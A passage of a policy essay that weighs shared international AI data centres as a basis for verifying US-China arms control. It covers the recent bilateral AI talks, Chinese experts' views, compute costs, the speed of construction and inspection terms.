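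Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable" because the risk of espionage and stolen models is too high. He also doubts that any adversary could join later. He proposes instead that allies share the site and rivals inspect it, so that the partnership becomes the main place for arms-control monitoring.

He gives two reasons why China might find an allied project more reassuring than a purely American one. First, a US president who wanted to use advanced AI in a surprise attack would have to share the plan with allies and companies. Second, the partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. They could pass some of this information on to Beijing, along with edited versions of their safety tests.

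The second reason is stronger because it relies on records that would exist anyway. But an American company also has to plan its training runs in writing, and a treaty could require it to hand over the same information. The first reason depends on allies being willing to object. Britain's partners in Urenco have so far not publicly objected to its request for help with submarine fuel, and China would probably expect America's allies not to object either. China would have even more reason to expect this if those allies had no vote.

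Belfield also argues that a huge partnership would reassure rivals that no member was hiding a project of similar size, since few could afford both. That seems right for the largest training runs. It would offer little reassurance under a treaty with a low limit on training, because a member could exceed the limit with a small fraction as many chips as the partnership had.

### What the United States and China have agreed

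The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. During President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, they agreed to start a new dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

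The dialogue took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups.

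On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports this speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

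Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The promise may be valuable, but it concerns how armed forces use finished models. An inspector in a data centre could count every chip and re-run every training job and still not know whether an officer would be consulted before an attack.

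None of these steps requires either country to declare its data centres, admit inspectors or share computing hardware. Meanwhile, their compute policies have moved further apart. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

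The talks are less than a year old, and arms control has often begun with hotlines and exchanges of information, so it is too early to call them a failure. But the two countries have not started to negotiate inspection, and joint ownership would require considerably more of them than inspection would.

### What China might accept

China's official position sounds more open to cooperation but also lacks detail. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but he doesn't mention inspection or shared facilities.

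Chinese scholars are more specific, and those quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mostly favour small steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation with the United States unrealistic. She suggests exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the agreement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add more detailed rules for assessing risk.

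Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to setting terms for verification. She wants China and the US to share their methods for evaluating models and their reports of safety incidents, but says China would refuse to join compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI or cloud services, and against letting a few technological powers form a closed club.

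Belfield's partnership would be that kind of club. A site that China partly owned would answer Cai's objection better, because China would have a vote on the rules. But China would also have a say in a treaty it negotiated as an equal, and that treaty could leave both countries' data centres under their present owners.

Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If China and the United States each built shared sites with their own partners, the members of each group could monitor one another, but neither group would know more about the other than it does now.

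### What members would gain

Access to chips is probably the strongest incentive the United States can offer its allies. Under Belfield's plan, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or perhaps only to it, so companies and governments that stayed out would have to use older ones. Members would receive the finished models through an online service, or as copies held by licensed and monitored organisations in their own countries.

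The same offer would be less attractive to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne). He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on American suppliers later, so it is unlikely to want a share in a data centre full of American chips.

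Mid-sized economies care most about a guaranteed supply of compute. Most countries had little interest in nuclear consortia because they could already buy reactor fuel from several reliable sellers. Governments can now rent compute just as easily, but nearly all the sellers are American or Chinese. The American rule of November 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut some customers off. But a shared site would offer less independence than it seems to. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their project would need American chips, so the US government could still slow it down or stop it from expanding.

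Sharing the cost appeals to every government. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. Several governments could each borrow part of that sum, so none would risk all of it on one project. They could also start with one pilot site and decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation.

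### The price of the machines

The companies that own today's data centres need partners less. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centres is close to $1 trillion.

Belfield thinks that nationalising the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars at market prices, and that seizing them without payment would face strong legal and political opposition. Buying only the sites would be cheaper. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which is what New Carlisle cost, the five largest known data centres would cost about $220 billion, and all the compute under American control about $1.75 trillion.

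The owners would want more than these construction costs. At the illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, Amazon would take in about $12 billion a year from New Carlisle, enough to cover the construction cost in three years, before running expenses. It would be unlikely to sell the site at cost unless the law forced it to. But chips lose value quickly, so if a government negotiated for two years, the machines would be worth much less by the end.

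The money that governments have promised so far is small by comparison. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments, which at New Carlisle's price would pay for between 400,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 per cent of today's world stock. Their cost projections, published in November 2025, put the hardware of a leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Those figures already look far too low, since New Carlisle has cost well over the 2028 projection. Its price includes the building, but computing equipment usually makes up most of the cost of a data centre.

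Partners could avoid buying anyone out by sharing only new sites, but a one-third share in everything built worldwide in 2026 would still have cost more than $300 billion. Belfield would therefore keep the companies in the partnership and let them profit from it. This is sensible because the companies have the engineers, and investors are already willing to pay.

### Speed

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that getting a site running quickly matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a site as large as New Carlisle would lose more than $5 billion.

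International agreements are slow. The Treaty of Almelo took effect 16 months after the partners signed it, and the world's stock of AI chips would more than triple in that time at its recent rate of growth. Companies would also hesitate to put their chips in a facility if its owners had to consult three parliaments before expanding it.

The model also ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the best places for a shared site, mainly because they build fastest, and Germany as the worst. This is awkward because partners who chose a site for commercial reasons would tend to pick either the United States, which already has most of the world's compute, or the Emirates, where drones have recently hit data centres. If war delayed projects in the Emirates by 18 months, the country would fall to fourth place.

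But governments could use companies' desire to open quickly as leverage, because they control permits and often grid connections. The model implies that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year earlier. A government that offered a quick permit could ask for a lot in return, perhaps including foreign inspectors or a minority stake for its partners. Inspectors would probably be the easier request, since they would not take any of the company's profits.

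### Secrecy and military work

Security measures that protect models from capable states would also exclude many of the people joint ownership is meant to include. Belfield notes that many government facilities employ only citizens and may reject those with close friends or family in an adversary country. Staff may need permission to travel and may have to work in small, windowless rooms without their own phones. A site that applied these hiring rules strictly would employ no Chinese engineers and perhaps few French ones.

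The United States shares highly sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and a partnership could clear staff from those countries in the same way. But that works because the governments already trust each other, so it does not help between governments that lack that trust, where verification matters most.

Military work would divide even close partners. Britain might want a shared site to help with weapons research that Japan would find politically difficult to support. The United States would expect first access to any military benefit, as it has with the F-35. Banning all military work would make the site easier to explain to China, but the American government would have to keep separate machines for its armed forces, which Chinese inspectors would most want to see.

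### Terms that would help a verifier

A partnership would be much more useful for verification if its members agreed to do large training runs only at the shared sites. Inspectors could then treat any large run by a member elsewhere as a violation. Members would also have to admit inspectors from countries outside the partnership and control what happens to the model weights after training.

| Term | US-led allied partnership (Belfield) | Mid-sized economies (Abecassis and colleagues) |
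|---|---|---|
| Members stop large training runs elsewhere | gradually, through control of chip sales | not proposed |
| Inspectors from outside the partnership | possible at a late stage | not proposed |
| Control of finished models | central service or licensed, monitored holders | left to the founding members |
| Partners share the main decisions | no, the United States decides | yes |

Neither plan contains all four terms. Belfield's does more to close the gap outside the shared sites, since private and national projects could eventually join the partnership. He would let projects stay out, relying on their lack of new chips to keep them behind.

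Buying up new AI chips would take a long time to work. Suppose the partnership bought every new chip in the world for a year, and the world's stock grew 2.5 times, from 50 million H100-equivalents to 125 million. The 50 million sold earlier would still be outside the partnership, and would make up 40 per cent of the total. The partnership would also sell its older chips when it bought new ones, which would add to the number outside. And it could not buy the chips that China makes for itself.

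Mid-sized economies could more easily promise to give up large national sites because they have hardly any, but for the same reason their promise would be worth little to others. A promise from the United States would be the most valuable, but it would also require the country to give up the most, and its companies are now building faster than ever.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would together accept a strict rule about outside sites, but the chips would stay with their present owners. Martin and Kelly (2026) also rely on rules, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and use of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

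A more realistic first step for rivals might be to share the neutral data centre for re-running samples of training, which would be less valuable than a training site. It would hold secrets from both sides only for as long as a check took, and it would not need to make money. The mid-sized economies would be natural hosts. Abecassis and colleagues already see them as "trusted brokers", although of reliable AI products. Hosting the centre would give them a role in an agreement between the United States and China without requiring them to match either country's spending.
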